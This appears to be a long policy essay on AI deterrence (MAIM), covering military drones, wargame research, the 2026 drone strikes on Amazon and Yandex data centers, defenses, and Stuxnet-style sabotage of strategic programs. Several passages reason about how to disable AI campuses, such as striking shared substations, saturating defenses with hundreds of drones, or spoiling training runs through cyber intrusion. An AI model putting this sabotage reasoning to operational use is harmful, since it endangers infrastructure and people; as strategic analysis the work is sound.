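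Drones can both raise and lower D. An armed force that relies on a few airfields, large ships and expensive aircraft can lose much of its strength in the first hour if a rival attacks with thousands of cheap long-range drones. But a force made up of thousands of drones, stored in crates across a wide area, has much less to lose from a surprise attack. This was one of Replicator's aims. The benefit depends on drones replacing the vulnerable targets, however, and officials told Congress that Replicator would supplement the expensive systems, which leaves the carriers and air bases in place. *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement* (Klare, 2025) describes the same pattern after Hegseth's memo, with masses of disposable drones alongside a smaller number of costly uncrewed combat vehicles. In the near term, drones probably increase what each side can destroy in a first strike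 more than they reduce what it can lose in one.

By the other standard, the drone competition is unstable. Hegseth justified his program by the millions of drones that America's adversaries make each year, and another state will surely cite American orders to justify its own. Drones also go out of date quickly, so a state can't build enough and stop. The memo calls for small purchases refreshed every few months, and for retraining the drones' software every night on the day's data. Scharre thinks "arms race" is still the wrong term for military AI, which he puts at about 1% of the American defense budget. He sees a competition to work out how to use the technology.

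A competition of this sort can go on for a long time without bringing war closer, as long as it gives neither side an incentive to strike first. Such a rivalry is presumably compatible with MAIM.

### Drones as an outlet for rivalry

Drones are arguably a tolerable thing to compete over. They are cheap, nobody dies when one is shot down, and most carry a small explosive over a short distance. A drone with a range of 15 kilometers can't threaten Beijing or Washington unless somebody first carries it close. Losing the contest would hurt an army, but a government that still had its nuclear weapons would survive.

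Experience in Ukraine suggests that drones may favor the defender on land. With drones overhead, neither army can gather troops for an assault unseen, and Scharre counts this among the reasons that the front hardly moves. Russia used to attack in groups of 30 to 50, and RBC-Ukraine likewise credits the large number of drones with changing that. If a would-be invader of Taiwan or the Baltic states expected drones to hamper its attack in the same way, it would find a conventional war less tempting. That would reduce the chance of one of the situations in which attacks on AI infrastructure are most likely.

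Building drones would not satisfy a government's wish for superintelligence or make it compete less over AI. The whole Drone Dominance Program costs $1.1 billion over two years, whereas frontier AI requires hardware worth many times that, so a government can pursue both. Drones are therefore tolerable only if they do little harm to the deterrence regime.

Speed is the first reason to expect harm. Warships have had an automatic mode for shooting down incoming missiles since the 1980s, because a crew cannot react in time. Militaries have used it little, and in 2003 American Patriot batteries, a similar system on land, were involved in accidental attacks on their own side. Scharre imagines this kind of automation spreading across an entire front. He compares the danger to stock markets, where trading programs have reacted to one another within milliseconds and caused a sudden crash. An exchange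 can then suspend trading, but nobody could suspend a "flash war" for the two armies fighting it. Militaries may not want to automate this much, but they could have little choice if an enemy's machines make decisions faster, even if they make them badly.

Drones also make a surprise attack harder to rule out. Moving an armored division takes weeks and satellites can watch it, whereas small drones fit in a shipping container or a truck, as Ukraine showed with its June 2025 raid on Russian bombers. A government in a crisis can therefore no longer feel safe because it sees no preparations, which makes p in the formula harder to reduce.

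The balance of forces also becomes harder to judge. Generals can count a rival's ships and tanks and conclude that they shouldn't fight, but they can't compare two swarming algorithms without a battle between them. Scharre lists this uncertainty, along with people's common tendency to overrate AI, among the ways that AI could make war more likely. He also sees a stabilizing effect, since better surveillance makes it harder to prepare an invasion in secret, and he doesn't claim to know which effect is stronger. Nightly retraining would add to the uncertainty, because an analyst who obtained a drone and studied it for a month would learn how an outdated version behaved.

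Finally, a leader who would hesitate to send pilots into defended airspace may not hesitate to send drones. This matters for sabotage of AI projects because an explosive drone is a cheap way to carry out a kinetic attack. In the earlier worked example, the threshold for attacking a commercial data center in peacetime was a suspicion of about 43%. If the attacker expected a drone to bring only half the retaliation of a missile, so that C fell from 10 to 5, the threshold would fall to about 36%. Researchers have studied parts of the question of whether victims respond more mildly to drone attacks.

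### Wargames, a survey and a four-day war

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, used what he calls comparative wargames. Groups of national security professionals managed nearly identical crises in which an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. Those who lost a drone retaliated less severely, and a survey experiment and historical cases produced similar findings. Lin-Greenberg calls this remote-controlled restraint. Leaders who lose a drone face less anger, including their own, and have no deaths to avenge. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing perhaps 150 people would have been disproportionate.

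In his later book, *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg argues that drones lead states to start more confrontations but also help keep those confrontations from escalating. This would be a mixed result for MAIM, which could survive many small incidents better than a few large ones, but during each incident someone could misread a failed training run as part of an attack.

The players in the wargames were responding to the loss of their own drone, not to a drone destroying something valuable on their territory. A government whose data center is burning has no special reason to show restraint just because the attacker risked no pilot. So these results give little support to the lower value of C in the example above, and they apply much better to an encounter between patrols than to sabotage.

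In *Cheap fights, credible threats* (2020), Stanford political scientist Amy Zegart argues that drones can make a threat believable because a state can keep up drone attacks for years with little pain to itself, leaving its opponent no hope of outlasting it. The usual theory holds that a threat is convincing when making it involves some sacrifice or risk, such as putting a government's own soldiers in harm's way. Under that theory, threatening to use drones is unconvincing because it shows that the government would rather not risk anyone. Zegart surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found such sacrifices and risks less persuasive than the theory assumes.

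If Zegart is right, mass-produced drones help MAIM in one respect, because MAIM depends on a believable threat of physical attack, even though the hope is that nobody will carry it out. But the officers were answering questions about threats in general, not deciding whether to give up a project they thought their country's survival depended on.

The most worrying experiment is a 2020 RAND wargame. For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues placed the United States, China and American allies in a future confrontation in East Asia, with both sides using autonomous systems widely. The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines may be worse than people at recognizing when an opponent is trying to de-escalate, and that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may weaken deterrence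 because allied or enemy leaders may see it as a sign of less commitment. This last point conflicts with Zegart's. Wargames like this explore what could happen but don't measure how often it would.

The three studies conflict less than they seem to. In Lin-Greenberg's games, people controlled the drones and had time to decide that a lost machine was not worth a war. In RAND's game, machines made some of the early moves, so the players had to deal with an escalation already under way. If restraint after the loss of a drone depends on people having the chance to exercise it, the danger comes more from removing human decisions than from the number of drones, and a state could buy millions of remotely piloted ones without much effect on crisis stability.

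The closest thing to a real test came in May 2025, when India and Pakistan became the first nuclear-armed states to attack each other with drones on a large scale. In April, gunmen had killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. On May 7, India struck sites in Pakistan with missiles and other guided weapons, and over the next few days both countries sent drones across the border. India reported 300 to 400 Pakistani drones over 36 places in a single night. Pakistan reported shooting down dozens of Indian drones, including Israeli-made Harops, which loiter in the air before diving into their targets. On May 10, the two countries struck each other's military bases with heavier weapons, then agreed to a ceasefire later that day.

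This can be read as restraint, since both governments could hit back while killing relatively few people and without losing pilots, and neither used nuclear weapons. But the drones did not replace missiles, which were fired both before and after them. India also used drones against Pakistani air defenses, including a radar at Lahore. An attack on radars leaves the defender partly blind and makes the next wave of missiles more effective, so the defender may reasonably see it as preparation for a larger attack. Four days of fighting cannot settle what would have happened without drones, but they do show that two nuclear powers can exchange hundreds of them and stop, at least when people choose the targets and outside governments press hard for a truce.

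### When a drone becomes a superweapon

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends drones but also counts "next-generation drones" among possible superweapons, alongside an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. Hendrycks and colleagues associate the drones with "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrents still worked, rather than a "strategic monopoly", which would also overturn the nuclear balance. Even so, they warn that merely pursuing a breakthrough could tempt rivals to act before it is too late.

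So a state that follows the paper's advice on weapons energetically enough might provoke the attack that the paper's other half describes. Washington's language adds to this risk. MAIM is supposed to stop bids for dominance, but the Pentagon has a Drone Dominance Program that promises a "technological leapfrog" over America's adversaries. Foreign officials know that program names exaggerate, but they still have to plan for the possibility that this one is accurate.

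A threshold based on drone numbers would be the easiest to check from outside, because factories are visible and parts can be traced. But numbers alone have not produced dominance. Ukraine and Russia each have millions of drones, and neither can break through on land. The advantage seems to come from having a kind of drone that the other side can't yet counter. Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats and neutralized Russia's Black Sea fleet, with warships worth hundreds of millions. This gave Ukraine a limited form of dominance, over one fleet in one sea, and did not provoke a nuclear response.

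A limit on autonomy would address the danger that RAND found, but it would be very hard to check because the same airframe can run software that requires a pilot's command or software that doesn't. Under Hegseth's memo, units should be able to receive new software within hours, so a fleet that an inspector certified as remotely piloted could become autonomous within a day.

A better line would separate drones that threaten nuclear forces from those that don't. An infantry squad's short-range attack drone does not threaten another country's deterrent, but a network of underwater drones that could follow missile submarines would, as would long-range drones that could find and destroy mobile launchers. A rival facing either would have to consider using its missiles before losing them. Hendrycks and colleagues already place a "transparent ocean", in which submarines cannot hide, in the more serious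 class of superweapons. However, the equipment on either side of this line overlaps. The Pentagon's 2026 deliveries to the Middle East included more than 100 uncrewed boats and submarines, partly for reconnaissance, and a machine that looks for mines could be a step toward one that looks for submarines. Outsiders could at least observe where the machines patrol, how many there are and how far they can sense, all of which differ between the two tasks.

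Another possibility, and the one closest to the logic of MAIM, is to judge a weapon by how a state developed it. Hendrycks and Khoja hold that the activity to deter is an intelligence recursion. On that view, any drone is acceptable if engineers developed it by ordinary means, even with a good deal of AI assistance. The same drone would be alarming if it came out of a recursion, because more breakthroughs would follow. This is probably the most coherent reading of the paper, and it explains how the paper can recommend drones in one chapter and warn about them in an earlier one.

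It works much less well for a rival who sees only the drone. If an American exercise in the Pacific revealed a swarm far better than anything China can field, Chinese analysts would have to guess whether a capable company or a secret AI model had written the software. In the worked example, a 40% chance of a hidden superintelligence project is just below the peacetime threshold for attacking a commercial data center. If seeing the swarm raised the analysts' estimate from 40% to 50%, they would be past that threshold. This could happen even if the swarm posed no danger to China's nuclear forces and no superintelligence project existed.

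How long the surprise lasts would matter too. Advantages in Ukraine have tended to be short because each side recovers the other's wreckage and copies what works. Hegseth's memo refers to the "technological half-life" of drones for this reason. If a rival expects to catch up within months, it can wait and learn more. But if one side's AI produced new designs faster than the other could copy them, the rival would have the same reason to act hastily as it would in a recursion, and it would not matter much whether anyone called the program a weapons program.

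### Rules for autonomous weapons

Governments have begun to seek agreed limits on autonomous weapons, more for humanitarian than strategic reasons. At a UN arms conference in Geneva on November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, they agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, as The Science Diplomat reported that month in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Governments did not decide whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

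Scharre thinks a total ban is unrealistic because the military incentives to automate are too strong, and he favors narrower measures that would work like the circuit breakers on a stock exchange. American officers often say that a person must stay "in the loop", but he notes that this is not official policy. A modest rule could still help with the problem that RAND's wargame exposed. Two navies could agree, for example, that their drones would not return fire near each other's ships without a human order. Each would then know that a single collision or stray shot could not start an automatic exchange of fire. Neither would need to inspect the other's code to benefit, because both sides could see a violation at sea, though only after it happened.

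Such rules would do less about drones built for dominance. A swarm could meet every requirement for human approval and still overwhelm an opponent, because one person can approve an attack by thousands of machines. The timing is also poor, because the experts' two years end in late 2028. By then, the United States expects to have bought its 200,000 drones and to have been running a command for autonomous warfare for about a year.

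## Drone strikes on data centers

Before 2026, analysts who wrote about physical attacks on AI infrastructure had few precedents besides Stuxnet and some raids on nuclear sites. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf, and in October Ukrainian drones struck five Russian sites in eleven days. These strikes are the first real evidence on whether a state can disable large computing sites by force and how long the owners need to recover. However, both attackers were fighting open wars, and neither was trying to stop a superintelligence project.

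### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

On March 1, early in the war between Iran and the United States, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. AWS told its customers that the drones damaged the buildings and disrupted the power supply, and that the fire suppression systems then caused water damage, according to *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, by Connor Martin for the Council on Foreign Relations.

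In September, AWS concluded that it could not restore the data and computing resources that customers had kept only at two of the three sites. Most customers had recovered much faster than the buildings by resuming work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

American forces were processing targeting data on Amazon's infrastructure in the region, which gave Iran a military reason to attack it, regardless of what else the computers were used for. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and their undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed. Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE, an AI campus originally planned to cover ten square miles. The project is reportedly under review, and the cost of insuring such sites in the Gulf has risen.

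This is probably the closest a threat of physical attack has come to changing the plans of a large AI project. It resembles MAIM only loosely, because Iran did not offer to spare the campus if its owners gave up a dangerous line of research. A threat like Iran's can drive investment to a safer country without persuading anyone to build less.

### The October strikes in Ukraine and Russia

Kyiv described its strikes as retaliation for recent Russian strikes on data centers in Ukraine, which had disrupted the internet and television broadcasts. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, places Ukraine's strikes in a wider campaign against the infrastructure of Russia's largest businesses. Ukraine had already hit oil refineries and online retailers' warehouses in that campaign, but not data centers.

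The main target of the drone strikes was Yandex, which provides Russians with search, maps, taxis, cloud computing and an AI assistant. The Associated Press gives the dates in Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026).

| Date | Site | Owner | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Sasovo | Yandex | Fire, complete halt |
| October 9 | Kaluga | Yandex | Part of the infrastructure disabled |
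| October 11 | Vladimir | Yandex | Complete halt |
| October 14 | Balakovo | Sberbank, Russia's largest bank | Site still unfinished, bank's systems kept running |
| October 18 | St. Petersburg | VKontakte, a social network | Extent of damage undisclosed |

Kaluga is roughly 300 kilometers from the Ukrainian border, Sasovo and Vladimir are between 500 and 600, and St. Petersburg is more than 800. All four are well within Ukraine's range. Ukrainian strikes on retail warehouses have reached Yekaterinburg, over 2,000 kilometers from the border, according to PBS's *Ukraine takes aim at Russia’s economy and morale*.

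The attack at Sasovo injured nobody, but the three Yandex strikes disrupted payments, online shopping, navigation and taxis across Russia, and some courts reportedly postponed hearings. Yandex had practiced for the loss of one of its six data centers, but it lost three, wholly or partly, in four days.

By October 14, Yandex had restored some of the AI services it sells to businesses, while others were still unavailable or limited, according to Vedomosti's *Yandex Cloud восстановила работу части ИИ-сервисов после сбоя* (2026). By October 29, the key functions of all its services were working again, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). On November 10, Yandex said it had recovered 97.16% of its cloud customers' data. The other 2.84% was permanently lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had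 no backups on the platform, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026).

The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) puts the facilities hit in October at about 11% of Russia's data center capacity and cites a Kommersant report that full repairs could take up to six months.

### Yandex's supercomputers

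Restored services are weak evidence that AI development has recovered, because a company can run a finished model on whatever chips it has left but needs a large group of chips working together to train a new one. Yandex trains its models on three supercomputers. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were in Sasovo and Galushkin was in Vladimir, so the strikes stopped all three.

Early reports suggested a disaster for Russian AI. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex's data centers could set back Russia's AI development* (2026), republished from the science outlet T-invariant, drew on interviews with four computing specialists. All four were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage, even if the flames never reached the supercomputers. Yandex cools its servers with fans that pull outside air through filters and past the racks, and during a fire they can also pull in soot.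 Soot conducts electricity, so small particles can cause short circuits by bridging the narrow gaps between wires on a circuit board. The smoke can also corrode the connections. The article estimated that cleaning could take months and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years, and it warned that Russia might fall behind Kazakhstan in AI as early as November.

Yandex gave a very different account on October 26. It said that none of the three supercomputers was damaged, and that it had already moved them out and was setting them up at new sites to keep running services and training language models. A source close to the company said the three work independently and do not need to share a building, according to Forbes Russia, as cited in Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026).

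Yandex's supercomputers most likely survived, more or less as the company says. Yandex has commercial reasons to play down its losses, but its claim is plausible, and the specialists were reasoning from the design of the cooling system. The loss of some customer data shows that the fires destroyed some equipment, but one part of a large building can burn while another only loses power.

Even so, the supercomputers were not working. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) quotes the company on what they would do "once brought back online", and Kommersant's *«Яндекс»: суперкомпьютеры компании не получили повреждений при атаках на ЦОДы* (2026) reported that they would start work soon. There seem to be no reports of their return by early December. Yandex therefore lost the use of its two Sasovo machines for at least eighteen days, and perhaps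 for more than eight weeks, though it may not have lost any of their chips.

### How a strike delays an AI project

AI chips need steady electricity, cooling, network connections and clean, dry air, and they stop working if any of these fails. The supporting equipment is bulky, often stands outdoors and burns or breaks easily, so a drone with a fairly small explosive can shut down a very expensive building. The chips are small for their value, and if they survive, their owner can move the racks by truck.

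How long the project stops then depends mainly on what the owner has in reserve. In Yandex's case, the estimates were:

- some weeks, if the chips survive and another site has power and cooling to spare;
- up to six months, if the chips survive but have to wait for repairs;
- years, if the fire ruins the chips and the owner can't buy more.

The last estimate has more to do with Russia's position than with drones. The supercomputers use Nvidia's A100, an American chip from 2020 that sanctions make hard for Russia to replace. An American lab that had the same fire could order new chips, though it might have to wait behind other buyers. China makes some of its own chips but has trouble getting the best ones. Export controls therefore make a country's existing chips more valuable as targets, which Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably welcome if the country were racing toward superintelligence.

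In Delaney's version of the deterrence argument, sabotage has to delay American projects by at least six months. A strike like the one on Sasovo would probably cause a shorter delay if the owner could move the chips, and might cause a delay of just six months if the owner couldn't. Either way, the project would keep its progress, since a lab can store copies of a half-trained model elsewhere, as Yandex's more careful customers did with their data.

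In the earlier inequality, suppose that drones make an attack on a commercial site almost certain to succeed, raising s from 0.5 to 0.9. If success permanently stopped a real bid, the attacker would avert the whole loss of 100, and striking would be worthwhile at a suspicion of only 27%. But if the project resumed after two months and the attacker averted only a quarter of the loss, the threshold would be 71%. The strikes of 2026 are good evidence that drones can hit data centers, but it is much less clear whether hitting them stops an AI project for long.

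The attacker may not know which of these has happened. For nearly three weeks in October, outside experts believed Yandex's supercomputers were badly damaged, and Yandex then said they were untouched. Ukraine didn't need to know, because it was content to disrupt the Russian economy. A state trying to stop an intelligence recursion would urgently need to know. If it believed the chips were intact, it would have a reason to strike again, so the victim would have a reason to pretend they were ruined. An attacker that expected this might keep striking a project that had already ended.

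The strikes also seem to have mostly damaged the wrong systems by the standards of MAIM, which is supposed to spare everyday AI services. Martin notes that two of the Yandex sites hosted both ordinary cloud services and AI computing. According to the company, the ordinary services and their data suffered lasting damage, while the supercomputers survived intact. A more careful attacker might have aimed at the hall housing the supercomputers, but both parts of a shared building usually depend on the same power and cooling.

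Following the advice to put large data centers in remote places would protect city residents from explosions and fires, but it wouldn't help people hundreds of kilometers away who can't make a payment because their bank's software ran at the site. To keep a maiming attack from disrupting ordinary life, a state would also have to keep its most advanced training runs in buildings used for nothing else. Those buildings would be easier to inspect, but also easier to find and attack.

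### Whether American and Chinese campuses are as exposed

Martin thinks the strikes will barely affect the global competition in AI, since Russia was already years behind. One Russian university estimates that the country trails the United States and China by three to five years. Chervonenkis, the most powerful of the Yandex machines, fell from 19th in the world rankings in 2021 to 101st in June 2026, according to ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках* (2026). The sites where American and Chinese companies train frontier models differ from Sasovo in several ways that matter to an attacker.

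Distance protects the United States more than China. A drone that can fly 2,000 kilometers could reach much of eastern China from South Korea or Japan, if those governments agreed to take part. The same drone couldn't reach the American mainland from anywhere in China. Beijing could launch drones from ships or use long-range missiles, but missiles are harder to distinguish from the start of a nuclear war.

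China could also launch drones from inside the United States, much as Ukraine launched its 2025 raid on Russian bombers from inside Russia. A cheap drone with a range of 15 kilometers can threaten a distant data center if someone brings it within range, and trucks make deliveries to a campus under construction all day. The obstacle is keeping the operation secret. Ukraine planned its raid during a war and had little to lose from discovery, but Chinese agents caught with explosives in the United States would create a crisis even if they had not yet sabotaged anything.

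Air defense would probably protect American data centers less than Americans might hope. It wasn't immediately clear why the defenses near the Yandex sites failed, but Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group told the Associated Press that Russia has too much territory to cover and too few systems. Russia had been at war for more than four years by then, whereas the United States, which is also very large, doesn't station air defenses around its factories and data centers in peacetime. Interceptors are also scarce. The war with Iran has drained American stocks of Patriot missiles, so an AI campus would have to compete with cities and armies for them.

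A large campus can't be hidden and is almost impossible to miss, but it can also absorb more damage. Martin gives the historical average for a data center as about 100,000 square feet. The original plan for Stargate UAE covered ten square miles, nearly 2,800 times that area, although buildings would occupy only part of it. A fire like the one that closed the whole site at Sasovo might close only one of many halls on such a campus. An attacker would do better to target something that all the halls share, such as the main electrical substation or an on-site power plant. Large transformers are made to order, and buyers often wait more than a year for them.

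Frontier campuses also rely more on liquid cooling, which T-invariant's specialists said gives better protection in a fire. Yandex had begun introducing it in the summer of 2026 but had probably not finished. With liquid cooling, soot is less likely to reach the chips, but the pumps and outdoor cooling units become more important targets.

The biggest difference is that frontier labs would have a harder time finding spare sites. Yandex's supercomputers hold a few thousand chips in total, few enough for the company to find room elsewhere, and Russia's digital ministry helped it find extra sites. A frontier training run may use hundreds of thousands of newer chips and as much electricity as a city. Companies build new campuses for these runs because no existing site can supply enough power, so a company that lost a campus's substation would have trouble finding a place to move its chips. It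 could spread them over many smaller sites, but the slower links between distant sites would hamper training.

A strike on a frontier campus would probably be harder than the one at Sasovo, but the project might take longer to recover. This suits MAIM fairly well, since few attackers could manage it and the delay might be long enough to matter. That fit would not last if owners responded to the events of 2026 by building more spare capacity.

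### More possible attackers

MAIM describes a standoff among a few great powers, each with an AI program it could lose. Neither Iran nor Ukraine is a leading AI power, yet each damaged its enemy's computing within days, using weapons that many countries can make or buy. As long-range drones spread, far more states will be able to sabotage a data center than could build a superintelligence.

Supporters of MAIM might see an advantage in this. Many countries would be in danger if someone lost control of a superintelligence, but few have any say in whether that happens. With cheap drones, a medium-sized country could threaten sabotage itself, and a government planning a bid for superintelligence could not buy off every possible saboteur.

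But the chance of a mistaken or reckless attack also grows with the number of states able to make one. Suppose each state independently has a 5% chance per year of striking a harmless site because it misread the evidence or had some other quarrel with the owner. The chance of at least one such strike in a year is just under 10% with two states and about 40% with ten. States that gain this ability later may also be harder to deter. A country with no valuable data centers can't suffer retaliation in kind, so the victim would have to threaten something else.

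The proposal would keep advanced chips away from rogue regimes and extremists, but that wouldn't prevent drone strikes on data centers. Data centers don't move and their coordinates are usually public, so a drone doesn't need an advanced chip to fly to one.

### The problem of fortification

The natural response to cheap drones is to defend the data centers. Russia's digital and defense ministries have discussed how to protect theirs, and Martin argues that governments and companies elsewhere can reduce the risk too. Such defenses conflict with Hendrycks and Khoja's advice not to harden AI projects in ways that would alarm rivals. A company and its insurers would find that advice hard to follow just after drone strikes had burned three of a competitor's buildings.

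The conflict is less severe than it first appears, because defenses that protect a data center against a small group may not protect it against a great power. If a campus's defenses stop each incoming drone with a fixed probability, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through depends heavily on how many the attacker sends.

| Drones launched | Defenses stop 90% | Defenses stop 99% |
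|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 50 | over 99% | 39% |
| 300 | nearly 100% | 95% |

If defenses stop 99% of drones, a terrorist group that sent ten would very likely fail, while a state that sent 300 would very likely get at least one through. The real advantage of a large attack is probably greater, since many drones arriving together can overwhelm the defenders. If each drone costs $50,000, which is a guess, 300 would cost $15 million, a trivial sum for a great power and a tiny fraction of the price of a frontier campus. Such defenses would match what Barnett and Scher want from computer security, which is to keep out criminals but not rival governments.

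Such defenses would leave MAIM's threat of force in place but make it cruder. A state that has to send 300 drones can't claim the attack was an accident or use it as a mild warning, and the victim may well take it for the start of a war. In the inequality, the defenses barely lower s for a great power, but they raise C, the harm it must expect from retaliation.

Defenses may not stay this modest. Owners don't know who will attack, so they will tend to buy the best protection available. An outsider can count the guns and radars around a campus, but can't easily tell whether they would stop 90% of an attack or 99.9%. Competition in drones will also keep improving defenses, because armies are buying counter-drone systems in large numbers. Once these systems are plentiful, somebody will install them around data centers. A state that follows the advice to compete in AI-enabled weapons is therefore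 also developing the means to weaken the threat of sabotage, so one of the conditions for combining the two policies is not met.

Other forms of protection affect deterrence differently. Backups protect customers' data very well without weakening deterrence. All the Yandex Cloud customers who used the platform's backup tools kept their data, and Yandex now switches the tools on by default for new virtual machines. Ukraine has limited the damage from Russian strikes by keeping critical data on servers in allied European countries, while Russia requires companies to store data at home. For an AI project, a foreign copy of the model would preserve past work but wouldn't supply the chips to continue it.

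Moving and scattering the hardware is a more serious problem for MAIM. Before October, anyone could look up which towns housed Yandex's supercomputers. The statement announcing their move, as Meduza quotes it, doesn't name the new sites, and the company continues to spread its cloud computing over more locations around Russia. This is sensible in a war and roughly what Mazarr recommends, but it keeps rivals from knowing where the most powerful computers are. MAIM depends on that knowledge, both for judging whether a project is dangerous and for disabling it if it is. A successful kinetic attack gives the victim a strong reason to hide whatever survives, so the next attack will be harder to aim and more likely to be launched by mistake.

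States could try to agree on which defenses are acceptable. The agreement would allow guns, jammers and interceptor drones around a declared site, but not burying a training cluster or concealing its location. Owners could then defend themselves against Iran or a terrorist group, while their largest projects would remain exposed to a great power. This would require much trust, however, and a country whose data centers have recently been hit is unlikely to want to disclose their locations.

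As defenses spread to ordinary data centers, they may alarm rivals less. Fortification is alarming partly because rivals take it as evidence of a secret bid for superintelligence. Suppose a rival initially puts the chance of a bid at 20%, and believes that 90% of such projects would fortify their sites but only 10% of ordinary operators would. Seeing interceptors around a campus should raise its estimate to about 69%, well past the 43% at which it would sabotage a commercial site in the original example. If 80% of ordinary operators also fortify because of the strikes on Yandex and Amazon, seeing interceptors should raise the estimate only to about 22%. The rival would then have no reason to attack a bank for protecting its servers. But the defenses around a real superintelligence project would also give the rival very little warning, so it would have to learn about the project in some other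 way.

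## AI for cyber operations and intelligence as tools of deterrence

Satellite images can show that a datacenter campus has grown or that its owners have added armed defenses, but not what its chips are doing. To learn that, a rival needs access to the project's people or computers. It then needs a way to stop the work, preferably without bombing a facility in another country. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on both espionage and sabotage, and frontier models are becoming a leading tool for each.

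In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that a state could spy on most AI companies with a single zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, in a phone or an office messaging program. Frontier models can look for such flaws and read the stolen material. A lab's internal messages might run to millions of pages in a language that few of an intelligence agency's analysts read well, and a model could search them overnight for signs that AI systems had taken over the lab's research. Sabotage draws on the same skills, since an attacker must understand a lot of unfamiliar code to spoil a training run.

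### What Stuxnet achieved

Stuxnet is the best-documented attempt to hold back a strategic program with software. According to The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012), the operation began in 2006, when President George W. Bush saw few good ways to stop Iran from enriching uranium. The Natanz plant had no connection to the internet, so the Americans and Israelis started with a small program to map its control system. They tested the attack on centrifuges that Libya had given up in 2003. The finished worm changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while operators in the control room saw normal readings. Centrifuges began to fail in 2008, and for years the Iranians blamed bad parts or their own staff.

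Accounts of the damage from Stuxnet differ. Albright, Brannan and Walrond used international inspectors' reports to estimate in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010) that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. They thought Stuxnet was a reasonable but uncertain explanation, because these centrifuges often broke anyway. The New York Times puts the loss some months later, at nearly 1,000 out of 5,000. The totals may differ because one counts installed centrifuges and the other only those spinning, but that doesn't explain the different dates.

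Experts disagree even more about how much Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program. ProPublica reported that Obama administration officials claimed a delay of 18 months to two years. But the plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the months when the centrifuges were breaking. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*, concluded that there was no setback and that Iran may even have benefited, because it learned to protect its plants while the rest of the world relaxed. Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013, according to the Cato Institute.

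The officials' figure is hard to reconcile with that growth, unless Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster. Albright and colleagues allow for this, since the plant produced far less than it was designed to. A delay of some months seems more plausible than one of two years, but nobody can observe how the program would have developed without the worm. It isn't clear that Stuxnet would have met Delaney's standard of a six-month delay.

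The operation lost its secrecy by accident in the summer of 2010, when a coding error let a new version of the worm spread to an engineer's computer at Natanz. When the engineer went online, the worm began copying itself around the world, and security researchers analyzed it. President Obama let the attacks continue, and according to The New York Times, the heaviest losses came after the exposure. A sabotage campaign can therefore continue after it is discovered, although the victim then knows what to look for.

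When the target is a rival AI project, preparation time is a bigger worry than exposure. The sabotage at Natanz took about two years from the proposal to the first broken centrifuges, and the equipment there changed slowly. The software in an AI data center changes constantly, and an intelligence recursion might last only months. A saboteur would therefore need to be inside the network long before deciding whether to act, and a lab that found the intruder couldn't tell whether it was there to spy or to sabotage.

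An older program, Fast16, is in one way a closer precedent because it targeted a computation. It spread through networks and silently altered the results of high-precision calculations, according to Schneier's *Fast16 Malware* (2026). Schneier thinks it was probably American and says its makers used it against Iran years before Stuxnet. Symantec analysts found that it interfered only with simulations of the kind weapon designers use to study how uranium compresses in a bomb, according to The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026). Researchers worked out its purpose only in 2026, so sabotage of a computation can stay hidden for many years. How much it slowed Iran is unknown. An AI developer would probably notice sooner because it monitors its training runs closely.

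*The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) reviews the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer's general explanation for results like these. A cyber operation can be fast, intense or well controlled, but improving one usually harms the other two. Stuxnet, for example, was intense and, for a while, well controlled, but it was slow. Jason Healey objects that many operations together can achieve what a single one can't. Jon Lindsay concluded from Stuxnet that complexity makes cyber offense harder than people assume and gives stronger states the advantage. These arguments date from a time when a sophisticated attack required years of work by scarce experts.

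### AI hackers in 2026

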